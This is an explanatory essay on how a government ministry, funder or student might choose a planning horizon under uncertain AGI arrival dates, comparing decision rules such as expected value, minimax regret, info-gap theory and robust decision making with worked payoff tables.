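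Self-driving cars shouldn't be the whole reference class for AI, because a different case would overturn the answer they give. Brin expected self-driving cars within five years, and the first driverless service for the public took eight, or 1.6 times as long. If the LEAP experts' 24-year wait for AGI stretched by the same factor, AGI would arrive in about 2064. AI researchers erred in the opposite direction when they expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and it took less than two. If the LEAP experts' wait shrank by that factor, AGI would arrive in 2027. Neither date deserves any confidence, because a single technology can't show how much such errors vary.

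A better method is to collect several cases and give most weight to those that resemble the decision at hand. A ministry that wants to know when hospitals will let AI treat patients without supervision can learn a lot from robotaxis, which also had to satisfy regulators and avoid rare, serious mistakes. If it wants to know when AI will take over AI research, software and mathematics are closer matches, though they don't involve judging which experiments are worth running.

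## How can a planner choose a horizon without trusting any one probability?

A planner can compare how each plan would turn out under several arrival dates before deciding how likely each date is. Occasionally one plan does so well under all of them that the planner can choose it without settling the date. More often the planner needs a rule for choosing between plans. Some rules use no probabilities, but they still depend on other judgements, such as which futures to consider and what result would be good enough.

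Suppose the ministry now has four plans. The sprint is the two-year programme of testing and emergency planning. The medium programme funds research teams for about eight years. The third plan builds long-lived institutions, with doctoral posts and a new institute. The mixed plan spends part of the budget on each of the three. The table shows how much harm each plan would prevent depending on when AGI arrives, scored on an invented scale from 0 to 100.

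| Plan | Early (by 2030) | Middle (2031–2040) | Late (after 2040) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Medium programme | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Long-lived institutions | 5 | 45 | 80 |
| Mixed plan | 40 | 50 | 45 |

The institutions score only 5 if AGI comes early, because they would have trained hardly anyone by then.

### Expected value

The ministry calculates a plan's expected value by giving each arrival period a probability, multiplying it by the plan's payoff in that period and adding up the results. It then chooses the plan with the highest total. Suppose a company leader gives the three periods probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while a sceptic gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With the leader's probabilities, the sprint has an expected value of 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 47.

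| Plan | Leader's odds | Sceptic's odds | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | **47** | 27 | 37 |
| Medium programme | 38 | 53 | **45.5** |
| Long-lived institutions | 24.5 | **62** | 43.25 |
| Mixed plan | 43.5 | 46 | 44.75 |

Averaging the two forecasts leads to the medium programme, which neither adviser would have chosen. It beats the mixed plan by less than one point, so a small change in the payoffs can reverse the result. If the ministry had scored the mixed plan at 43 instead of 40 for an early arrival, the mixed plan would have won with 45.8.

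The ministry can also work out how much weight on the leader's forecast it would take to change the decision.

| Weight on the leader | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | Long-lived institutions |
| 40% to 56% | Medium programme |
| 56% to 84% | Mixed plan |
| Above 84% | Sprint |

To choose the institutions, a ministry only needs to judge that the leader's forecast deserves less than 40% of the weight. The LEAP experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and the institutions are still the best choice however the ministry divides that 20% between the early and middle periods.

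Expected value uses everything the ministry believes about likelihood. The main worry, which the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe in *Tough enough?*, is that a plan that is best on the planner's best guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. The medium programme scores highest on the average forecast but only 20 if AGI arrives early. The calculation above also assumes that the ministry's choice doesn't affect the arrival date. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast that an event has a 20% chance gives a decision-maker little information about whether a particular action would change that chance.

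### Worst cases and regret

The *maximin* rule needs no probabilities. The planner chooses the plan with the highest minimum payoff. The minimum payoffs are 20 for the sprint, 20 for the medium programme, 5 for the institutions and 40 for the mixed plan, so the planner chooses the mixed plan.

This rule compares plans only by their lowest scores. If a fifth plan scored 39 for an early arrival and 100 for the other two periods, maximin would still favour the mixed plan, because its lowest score is one point higher. The result also depends on which futures the planner lists. Suppose the ministry adds a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, where the sprint scores 30, the mixed plan 15, the medium programme 5 and the institutions 0. The mixed plan's lowest score falls to 15 while the sprint's stays at 20, so maximin now favours the sprint. If the ministry adds a scenario in which AGI arrives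 next month, every plan scores zero in it, so they all tie under the rule.

*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested around 1950, is less pessimistic. A plan's regret in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the plan's own payoff. The planner finds each plan's largest regret and picks the plan for which it is smallest. In the example, the best payoffs are 60, 70 and 80.

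| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Medium programme | 40 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Long-lived institutions | 55 | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Mixed plan | 20 | 20 | 35 | **35** |

The mixed plan wins again, and this time the 2027 scenario wouldn't change the result. But if the institutions were worth 90 after 2040 instead of 80, the mixed plan's regret for a late arrival would rise to 45, while the medium programme's greatest regret would stay at 40. The ministry would then switch to the medium programme, even though it had learned nothing new about either plan.

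Adding a scenario can have the same effect. LEAP's median expert gives a 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century that AGI exists. Suppose that in a century without AGI the institutions are worth 70, because weaker AI systems still need oversight, while the medium programme is worth 35, the mixed plan 25 and the sprint 10. The mixed plan's greatest regret rises to 45, so the medium programme now has the smallest, at 40.

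Removing a plan can also change the recommendation. If parliament rules out the sprint, the best available payoff for an early arrival drops from 60 to 40. The medium programme's greatest regret falls to 30, while the mixed plan's stays at 35. To minimise its greatest regret, the ministry would now have to switch from the mixed plan to the medium programme, even though it was not going to choose the sprint. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious fault in 1954, since an unwanted option shouldn't affect the choice between the others.

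*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND book on long-term policy, lists further problems that Savage himself had described. Minimax regret can give too much influence to unlikely disasters. When a group uses it, a view held by one member can count as much as a view held by everyone else, and members can manipulate the result by lying about their beliefs. Economists and mathematicians have long known that such rules conflict with reasonable-sounding principles. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares several of these rules by the axioms they satisfy.

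### How wrong can the estimate be?

A planner who has a best estimate but doesn't trust it can use engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap theory*. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) advises the planner to start with the result they need, work out how wrong their estimate could be before each plan failed to deliver it, and choose the plan that tolerates the largest error. The economist Herbert Simon called seeking an adequate result rather than the best one *satisficing*.

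Suppose the ministry's best estimate is that the leader and the sceptic deserve equal weight, and it needs an expected payoff of at least 40. The medium programme meets this requirement until the leader's weight reaches 87%, so the ministry can underestimate that weight by up to 37 percentage points before the programme falls short. The mixed plan scores at least 40 in every period, so it meets the requirement however wrong the ministry is about dates.

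| Plan | Error tolerated if the ministry needs 40 | Error tolerated if it needs 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | Fails at the estimate | Fails at the estimate |
| Medium programme | 37 points | 3 points |
| Long-lived institutions | 9 points | Fails at the estimate |
| Mixed plan | Any error | Fails at the estimate |

When the ministry needs 45 instead of 40, the best choice changes from the mixed plan to the medium programme. Ben-Haim regards such reversals as normal in decisions under uncertainty, because the right choice depends on what the planner needs. But in the table, the best plan for a ministry that needs 45 tolerates an error of only three points, and nobody can estimate a company leader's reliability that precisely.

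Ben-Haim argues that the more robust plan is often also more likely to succeed, so a planner can often make the better bet without knowing the probabilities. In the simplest case, the ministry has an existing contract that will certainly be worth 42. If it needs 40, the contract will succeed, and no new plan can have a better chance. If it needs 50, the contract will fail, so a new plan is at least as likely to work. He says the result extends to many decisions in which every option is uncertain, though not to all of them. He also cites evidence of robust strategies in animal foraging and financial markets, where competition should eliminate those that bet badly. That evidence is less helpful for AGI, because a government won't get to repeat the decision thousands of times.

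Info-gap theory also has a calculation for pleasant surprises, which Ben-Haim calls *opportuneness*. The planner works out how wrong the estimate must be before a plan could produce an excellent result. If the ministry would count an expected payoff of 50 as excellent, the institutions reach it when the estimate is off by 18 points in the sceptic's favour, while the medium programme needs an error of 30 points. The other two plans can't reach it at any weight. A planner could use this to choose between two equally robust plans.

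The theory's most persistent critic is Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he writes its measure of robustness as the largest α for which r(d, u) ≥ r\* for every u in U(α, û). The planner's estimate is û, and U(α, û) contains every value within a distance α of û. The result of decision d when the true value is u is r(d, u), and r\* is the result the planner needs. Sniedovich objects that the search begins at û, which may be far from the truth when uncertainty is severe. He also argues, in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), that the rule is a form of maximin under another name.

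Ben-Haim replies that maximin requires the planner to know how bad things could get, whereas info-gap theory is for cases where nobody can bound the error. He adds that if a plan tolerates a very large error, the planner can be confident in it even when the starting estimate is far off. This is a good defence of the mixed plan when the ministry needs 40, but a poor one of any choice that depends on the starting point. If the ministry needs 45 and starts with the leader's forecast instead of the average, only the sprint qualifies, and it tolerates an error of just ten points.

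A planner has good reason to look for the plan that is acceptable under the widest range of beliefs, rather than the one that is best under the widest range, because similar plans can split the range over which they are best. In the example, the institutions are best for every weight on the leader from zero to 40%. The medium and mixed plans are each best over a smaller range, though together they cover 44%. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this with an election in which two similar candidates split the vote and a third wins. Approval voting avoids the problem by letting people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. If a payoff of 40 is acceptable, the mixed plan is acceptable over the whole range of beliefs between the leader's and the sceptic's, the medium plan over 87% of it and the institutions over 59%. The planner still has to decide where "acceptable" begins.

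### Scenario planning

Most organisations that plan for uncertain futures write scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how the future might unfold, rather than doing calculations of this kind. The planners list the forces that could shape events and choose the most important. They combine these into a few internally consistent stories, often only two or three, and discuss how their plan would fare in each. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built AI scenarios this way between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 parameters that could affect the course of AI, and had to keep revising the scenarios as AI developed during the project.

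Scenarios help people take an unfamiliar future seriously and talk about it. A South African exercise on the end of apartheid named its four scenarios on a theme of flight. "Ostrich" described a government that tried to carry on as before, and "Icarus" described a majority government that came to power quickly on promises it couldn't keep. According to Lempert and colleagues, even people who had never read the scenarios could use the names to argue about policy.

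A related method, *assumption-based planning*, begins with an existing plan. The planners list the assumptions that would ruin the plan if they proved false. They then look for ways to make those assumptions more likely to hold, and for hedges in case they fail. The ministry's institute depends on the assumption that AGI won't arrive before its first students graduate. The ministry could hedge by keeping a small team ready for emergencies, which is roughly what the mixed plan does.

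Lempert and colleagues see two weaknesses in ordinary scenario planning. The first is that any small set of scenarios is arbitrary and will leave out futures that matter. For the Chicago world's fair of 1893, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One correctly expected businesses to communicate mainly by electric transmissions, while another thought three hours would be a long day's work, and nobody in 1893 could have known which essays to plan around. The second weakness is that people find a story more convincing if it turns on one dramatic event than if change accumulates slowly. A ministry that reads a vivid account of an intelligence explosion may therefore neglect a future in which AI takes over office work gradually across 20 years.

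Scenario planning also lacks a systematic way to compare plans. After a day of discussion, the ministry might understand all three arrival periods better and still not know whether to choose the medium programme or the mixed plan.

### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* combines scenarios with computer modelling to address both weaknesses. It grew out of work at RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that one of them was studying climate change and the other the transition of eastern Europe's communist countries to market economies, while their colleague Steven Bankes was trying to work out how an imperfect computer model could still inform a decision.

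The analysts first list the available actions, the uncertainties that the decision-maker can't control, how these might interact, and the measures different people would use to judge the result. For the ministry, the actions are ways to divide its budget. The uncertainties include the arrival date, how long an institute takes to become useful, and how quickly AI improves after it reaches human level. A computer simulates each plan under hundreds to millions of combinations of these uncertainties and calculates its regret in each. It then searches for combinations in which the most promising plan does badly. The analysts use these failures to improve the plan and run the search again. They finish with a plan that has small regret across a wide range of futures, and a description of the futures in which it would still fail.

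Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert modelled an economy of varied households and firms that could learn about new technologies by using them. They selected 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent the much larger number possible, and identified the five assumptions that mattered most to the choice. They then worked out which beliefs would make each policy the best choice. Combining the tax and subsidy was better than the tax alone if a planner gave at least moderate probabilities both to severe climate damage and to an economy that departed from standard assumptions about learning and economies of scale.

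In robust decision making, the planner starts with a candidate plan, identifies the beliefs that would make it a bad choice, and then asks whether those beliefs are credible. In a conventional study, the planner settles the probabilities first and uses them to calculate the best plan.

The ministry can try this on the mixed plan. Suppose it counts the plan as a failure if its expected payoff is more than ten points below that of the best alternative. If the probability of a middle arrival is 30%, the mixed plan fails only when the chance of AGI by 2030 is below about 19%, because the institutions then do much better. At the other extreme, when the chance of AGI by 2030 is 70%, the sprint is only eight points ahead, so the mixed plan doesn't fail.

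The ministry therefore has to decide whether anyone could reasonably put the chance of AGI by 2030 below 19%, not whether AGI is more likely in 2029 or 2045. *AI 2027* would suggest that no one could, but the LEAP experts' figures imply a chance below 19%, so the ministry can't dismiss the possibility that the chance is that low.

The analysts would next try to repair the plan. Perhaps the ministry could design the mixed plan so that it can expand the institute in the 2030s if AGI hasn't arrived. Preparing for that would cost a little at first, so the payoffs might be 36, 48 and 62. With the middle probability still at 30%, the new plan fails only if the chance of an early arrival is below about 4% or above 68%. With the LEAP experts' figures instead, the plan's shortfall against the institutions is 8 to 14 points, down from 21 to 27, depending on how much of the panel's 20% falls before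 2031. None of the original four plans was this good, so the ministry could not have found this one just by applying a rule for choosing among them.

When Lempert and colleagues tried their method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, they too found that no fixed near-term strategy was robust. They got better results from strategies that later decision-makers could adjust as they learned more.

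Robust decision making can fail if the model leaves out a future that matters. Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include futures that seem implausible, because omitting an important one does more damage than including an implausible one, but they acknowledge that there is no widely accepted standard for judging the software that generates the futures. A model's structure is also harder to vary than its numbers. For example, a model of AI policy might test every arrival date from 2027 to 2100 and still wrongly assume that governments will be able to see AGI coming.

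The planner must also decide how much regret is too much, because the method doesn't set a limit. The ministry chose the ten-point limit above, and under a 20-point limit the original mixed plan would have been acceptable even using the sceptic's odds. There is also little evidence that planners who use the method get better results decades later. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the techniques are too new for anyone to have observed this, and that studies so far have looked at how decision-makers use and perceive them.

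### RAND's advice on AI forecasts

RAND's 2026 study of AGI forecasting recommends a simpler version of this approach. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to find the best plan for one predicted date. They compare AGI with a war over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. Defence planners disagree about how likely such events are but prepare for them anyway, because they are plausible, would have serious consequences and would require a response that takes time to arrange. Sarma and colleagues think planners should give particular attention to scenarios that nobody has adequately prepared for.

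They then divide policies by how much their value depends on the arrival date.

| | Worth having on any timeline | Worth having only on some timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Government experts who understand AI; the ability to test AI systems; tracking of AI's abilities; forums for international coordination | Strict safety requirements in the near term, which assume an early arrival; waiting to see how jobs change before helping workers, which assumes a later one |
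| What planners should do | Make them a priority whatever they believe about dates | State the assumption about dates and review it as evidence comes in |

The policies in the first group build general abilities, so they would also be useful if AGI came from a method quite different from today's. Companies and research funders have equivalent options, such as safety research and better measurement of what AI can do. Another recent RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), takes a similar approach. It argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

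Some policies have parts in both groups. A government can wait for evidence of job losses before it pays for large-scale retraining. But Sarma and colleagues warn that creating the retraining programmes and improving unemployment insurance would take years of legislative and administrative work. The government would have to start that work well before the losses appeared.

The division is useful, but "worth having on any timeline" overstates the case for some policies in the first group. Government expertise is valuable in 2030 only if the experts are in place by then. The ministry's institute would build this kind of expertise, and it scores 5 if AGI arrives early. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and they advise governments to start immediately with the measures that take effect fastest.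 A planner should therefore check each policy's lead time before treating it as safe on every timeline. Hiring ten experienced testers this year might pass that check, but a new doctoral programme wouldn't.

These policies also take money from other uses. The mixed plan is acceptable in all three periods but best in none, and if AGI arrives after 2040, the ministry will have prevented 35 points less harm than it could have. Whether that loss is reasonable depends partly on whether an early arrival deserves extra weight because people would be less prepared for it.

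### Doesn't every choice imply probabilities anyway?

Many decision theorists think planners can't avoid probabilities, because the ministry has to choose something and each choice makes sense only on certain beliefs. If the probability of a middle arrival is 30%, the original mixed plan has the highest expected value of the four plans only when the chance of AGI by 2030 is between 38% and 52%. A minister who chooses it for its low regret is acting as if the chance were in that range, even if they have never considered it. On this view, the minister would do better to state a probability openly, so that other people can criticise it. The philosopher John Broome similarly advises climate policymakers to make the best estimates they can and maximise expected value.

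Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds doesn't avoid the problem. If the ministry counts early, middle and late arrival as one future each, it in effect gives each a probability of one third. The medium programme then has the highest expected value, at 46.7. If the ministry divides the late period into "2041 to 2060" and "after 2060" and keeps the same payoffs for both, each future gets a probability of one quarter and the institutions have the highest expected value, at 52.5. The result changes only because the table has an extra column. A computer model with a million futures has the same weakness, because the analysts decide which futures to generate and how many of each kind.

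Savage argued that a planner who is uncertain about the probabilities themselves still ends up with a single probability. Suppose the ministry thinks the leader's odds and the sceptic's odds are equally likely to be right. Then its probability of an early arrival is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%.

Defenders of robust methods can reply that the evidence sometimes doesn't support a single probability. Philosophers who accept *imprecise probabilities* think that a reasonable person may instead have a range, such as 10% to 60% for AGI by 2030. They consider the range itself the appropriate response to poor evidence, not a sign that the person hasn't yet found the correct number within it. If they are right, the ministry can measure how much of the range supports a plan without treating that measurement as a probability, and Savage's argument doesn't apply.

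Mogensen and Thorstad think this reply may work for a planner who compares plans across a range of probabilities. It doesn't work for one who counts futures, because exactly one of the futures will happen, and a measure of the number in which a plan does well looks very much like a probability. They also point out that writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists and so undermines the claim that there is only a range.

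Even if every choice implies probabilities, the planner needn't know them before starting. Lempert and colleagues find probabilities more useful late in an analysis, once only a few uncertainties still matter. The planner can then work out how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. There is usually a range over which the same plan remains the best choice, and improving the plan can widen that range. With the middle probability at 30%, the repaired mixed plan beats all four original plans whenever the chance of AGI by 2030 is between 24% and 53%. Two advisers who put that chance at 25% and 50% could therefore agree on the plan without resolving their disagreement.

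Planners can still use the Bayesian objection as a check. After choosing a plan by any of these methods, they should work out which probabilities would make it the best choice and ask whether they can accept those probabilities. If the ministry picks the original mixed plan for its low regret but gives AGI by 2030 only a 15% chance, it should either change the plan or explain why being unprepared for an early arrival would be worse than its payoff table shows.

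## Should a planner prepare for an early date that is less likely than a later one?

A planner should prepare for the less likely early date if the work would do enough extra good in that case and the planner can finish it in time. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, few people will have prepared for it, so each of them may make an unusually large difference. But many useful projects take longer than that, and preparing for an early date has drawbacks if transformative AI doesn't arrive by then.

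### Weighing an early window against a later one

A planner can divide the future into windows in which transformative AI might arrive, and multiply three numbers for each window. These are the probability that AI arrives then (p), the influence that finished work would have in that case (i), and the share of the project the planner would have finished by then (s). The project's value is the sum over all the windows:

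value = p₁ × i₁ × s₁ + p₂ × i₂ × s₂ + …

Suppose the ministry gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years, which is Ord's figure, and a 60% chance of arriving in the following decades. It ignores the remaining 20%, in which transformative AI comes too late for today's work to matter, or never comes. It is comparing two projects that would both be ready in time, one useful only in the early window and the other only in the later window. If influence in the later window counts as 1, the later project is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If influence in the early window is i, the early project is worth 0.2 × i, so the projects are worth equally much when influence is three times as great in the early window.

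The result changes quickly if the ministry can't finish the early project.

| Share of early project finished in time | Share of later project finished in time | Early influence needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3 times |
| 50% | 100% | 6 times |
| 20% | 100% | 15 times |
| 50% | 50% | 3 times |

Most real projects have some use in both windows. Suppose the ministry's testing programme would be 90% complete if AI came early, and the institute only 10%. In the later window, the institute would be finished. If none of the testing work were still useful by then, the testing programme would need 3.75 times as much influence in the early window as in the later one to match the institute. If 40% were still useful, it would need 2.25 times as much. People who favour preparing for early dates often argue that early work stays useful, because a team that learns to test today's models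 can go on to test later ones.

The probabilities matter just as much. The LEAP experts' 20% covers the whole period up to 2039, so they would presumably give the next five years a lower probability. If the early window had a 10% chance and the later one still had 60%, a planner would need six times as much influence in the early window to break even. Kokotajlo forecast in early 2026 that AI was more likely than not to arrive in the early window, so he needs no extra influence to justify preparing for it. He and Erdil can therefore agree on preparing for the early window even though they give it very different odds.

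### Why influence may be greater if AI comes early

An extra year of safety work can be worth more if advanced AI arrives early, because less work will have been done by then. Cotton-Barratt (2015) makes this case in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and it might take a hundred years of one researcher's work or a hundred thousand. He argues that in such cases each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so the value of one more year of work is inversely proportional to the total. If researchers put in 1,000 working years before an early arrival and 10,000 before a late one, an extra year is worth ten times as much in the early case.

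Cotton-Barratt used estimates from researchers at his institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Their median estimate was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival. They expected the problem of later AI to receive ten times as much work in total, and they thought work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, because people could see more clearly what it required. These estimates imply that extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

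He then made the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and both efforts keep growing exponentially. Someone who makes a field 1% bigger today leaves it 1% bigger whenever AI arrives, so having less time no longer favors the early problem. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, making work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable.

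Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models and says they give only weak support for putting more effort into early arrivals. The individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest answers in the first model gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. The medians are 11 years old, and far more people now work on AI safety. The reasoning is more useful than the number because it identifies what a planner needs to estimate.

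Apart from less crowding, today's planners have more influence if AI arrives soon because they already know which companies and governments will be involved and roughly what the systems will look like. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a January 2026 research note by the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, points out that many people in AI safety work at or with the leading companies. They would probably lose much of the influence this gives them if a government took over the leading project or the project moved to China. Later dates also give other people time to correct mistakes. A bad safety standard written in 2027 matters less if AI arrives in 2042, because officials will have had 15 years to replace it.

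### What a short horizon leaves out

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued for a different order of work. The surveys he cited put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. He compared planners to nearsighted people, who see a danger less clearly the further away it is. Someone who spends a decade on a technical problem may therefore discover that it was the wrong problem or that others would have solved it anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

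Other kinds of work gain value from an early start. Choosing a better direction helps more the sooner it happens, and so does training, because people can use their skills for longer. Early recruiting helps because new members can recruit others. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also needs an early start because its steps must be done in order, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

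Ord's and Cotton-Barratt's arguments are more compatible than they first seem. Planners preparing for an early arrival of transformative AI have to work directly on the problem, because there is no time to train anyone else. For a later arrival, today's planners can do more by building a field of researchers who will understand the problem better than they do.

In his Forethought essay, Ord gives examples of how much a slow project can achieve. He and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord first met the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. Ord chose projects that succeeded, so a planner can't use his examples to estimate how often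 such projects fail.

A project with a very large potential benefit can be worth doing despite a considerable risk that it will finish too late. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord says that the risk of being overtaken by AI might cut the expected value of five years' work by a fifth, or even by half. A project that would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one would still achieve five times as much on average after losing half its expected value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for the possible arrival of AI.

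Some goals cannot be achieved within two years. Ord told Wiblin that starting a European alternative to the leading American AI projects would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important thing to work on if it were ten years away.

Besides influence over whether AI takes power from people, it also matters how good the future would be if people kept control. The forum version of MacAskill and Taylor's note gives each author's estimate of the chance that such a future would be close to the best possible. Taylor gives 0.21 if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 and 0.27 if that happens by the end of 2035. MacAskill gives 0.044 and 0.068. They rate 2027 lower mainly because a very fast change would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

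On these estimates, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill) than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable, even before the planner considers which date is more likely. If the same ratios applied to the ministry's two windows, the break-even influence would rise from three times to between 3.9 and 4.6 times. But both give lower estimates for 2045 than for 2027, largely because they expect authoritarian governments to have more control over AI by then. Taylor calls several of her inputs illegible guesses, so the ratios illustrate how to include such a factor in the calculation but don't establish its size.

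### What if the early date passes?

A planner who warns of an early date may find it harder to be taken seriously later. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes quietly, because so many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. He thinks people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI could have lost much of their power by 2035 as a result.

The formula can also account for a false alarm reducing later influence. Suppose the early window has a 20% probability and the later one 60%, and influence is three times greater in the early window. A public campaign that raised early influence by 10% would gain 0.2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.06. If the memory of a false alarm then reduced influence in the later window by 10%, the loss would be 0.6 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.06, which cancels the gain. A planner who expects a larger loss shouldn't run the campaign in that form.

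Fear of embarrassment can also lead people to prepare too little. Cotton-Barratt imagines someone who gives early AI a 1% chance. If AI doesn't arrive early, people will probably look back and think the chance was practically zero and the work was a waste. Few researchers want to spend 20 years on something that will probably look foolish, even if it was worth doing. He thinks this fear deters people from preparing for an early date more than the appeal of an immediate problem attracts them.

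The ministry can limit the damage to its credibility by stating its odds. If it announces a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, it should say in the same announcement that transformative AI will probably not arrive in that time. It will also lose credibility if it says nothing and transformative AI arrives early.

A short horizon can also harm staff. Ord describes the work as a race that could turn out to be a sprint or a marathon. A testing team that works 70-hour weeks and postpones all training because it expects AGI in 2028 may have lost its best people by 2032, when the country might need them more. The ministry would then have increased the share of work finished in the early window by reducing it in the later one.

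Plans that fit today's politics too closely can also become less suitable over time. Ord notes that by 2035 today's leading AI companies might be gone after an investment bubble burst, China might have built a strong chip industry of its own, and high unemployment might have made voters much more supportive of regulation. He advises people who take later dates seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please current company and government leaders.

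### Is it always worse to prepare too little?

Many people justify early preparation by saying that preparing too much does less harm than preparing too little. Sarma and colleagues lay out this argument from the *asymmetry of costs* by comparing two cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while officials improvise rules in a panic. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that prepared in the 2020s will mainly have paid early for experts, testing and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

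Excessive caution also does harm that is hard to see. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go towards present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, make it harder to release open-source models, and restrict AI that would help defend computer networks. They may also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. These losses come slowly and are spread across many people, so officials can easily give them too little weight compared with a vivid catastrophe.

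Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. Suppose the ministry values preventing a catastrophe at €10 trillion. An official could then justify spending €100 million on a programme by claiming that it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by one in 100,000. Nobody could measure such a small change, so every department could make the same claim.

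Cotton-Barratt's approach avoids part of this difficulty by comparing only projects that reduce the same kind of risk, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out. A finance minister may increase the total budget for AI safety because of the asymmetry, but deciding how much of that budget should go to preparing for early dates still requires estimates of the ministry's influence and how much work it can finish.

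The asymmetry is also much stronger for some measures than for others. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building test facilities too soon does far less harm than being surprised by a dangerous capability. A government can close a test facility that it doesn't need. Strict rules on developers may be much harder to reverse once companies have adapted to them, so the worst outcome alone is not enough to justify adopting them early.

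### Would more precise dates change the plan?

Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that different forecasts mostly wouldn't change what a planner should do. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, and considers that policy sensible on almost any forecast. She thinks a plan that changes with every new forecast was probably too fragile to begin with. She has seen people drop projects that would have peaked around 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They mistakenly counted only work that would be complete by the median date, ignoring both what they would achieve before then and the chance that AI would arrive later.

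Critics of this view reply that most people who make important decisions haven't spent years reading about AI, and that forecasts based on data have helped persuade some of them to take it seriously. Even a campaign for a pause depends partly on dates. If it needs eight years to win over a parliament, it will be unfinished if transformative AI arrives in the early window, and its leaders might do better to seek a weaker measure that could pass next year.

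Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, modelled a funder choosing between short and medium timelines. A funder that went from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones could make its spending 40% more valuable by adjusting it to match. For the opposite change in belief, the gain was 20%. On his assumptions, wrongly expecting a late arrival loses more value than wrongly expecting an early one. But Cook also found that small changes in belief hardly affect the best schedule, especially for a funder that starts near 50–50, whose spending already suits both possibilities fairly well.

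### A student, a funder and a government

Planners who accept the same 20% and 60% probabilities can reasonably choose different horizons, because they differ in what they can finish and how much influence they have. For example, a student could start a job in AI safety now or take a doctorate first. Suppose the doctorate would double what the student could contribute in the later window, but they would be only a fifth as useful if AI arrived while they were still studying. If they would have three times as much influence in the early window as in the later one, the expected value of the job is 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2 and that of the doctorate is 0.2 × 3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.32, so the doctorate is slightly better.

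Another student has an offer from the safety team of a leading AI company, where early influence might be ten times as great. For this student, the job is worth 2.6 and the doctorate 1.6. Both students are right to follow their own figures, even if they agree about when AI will arrive.

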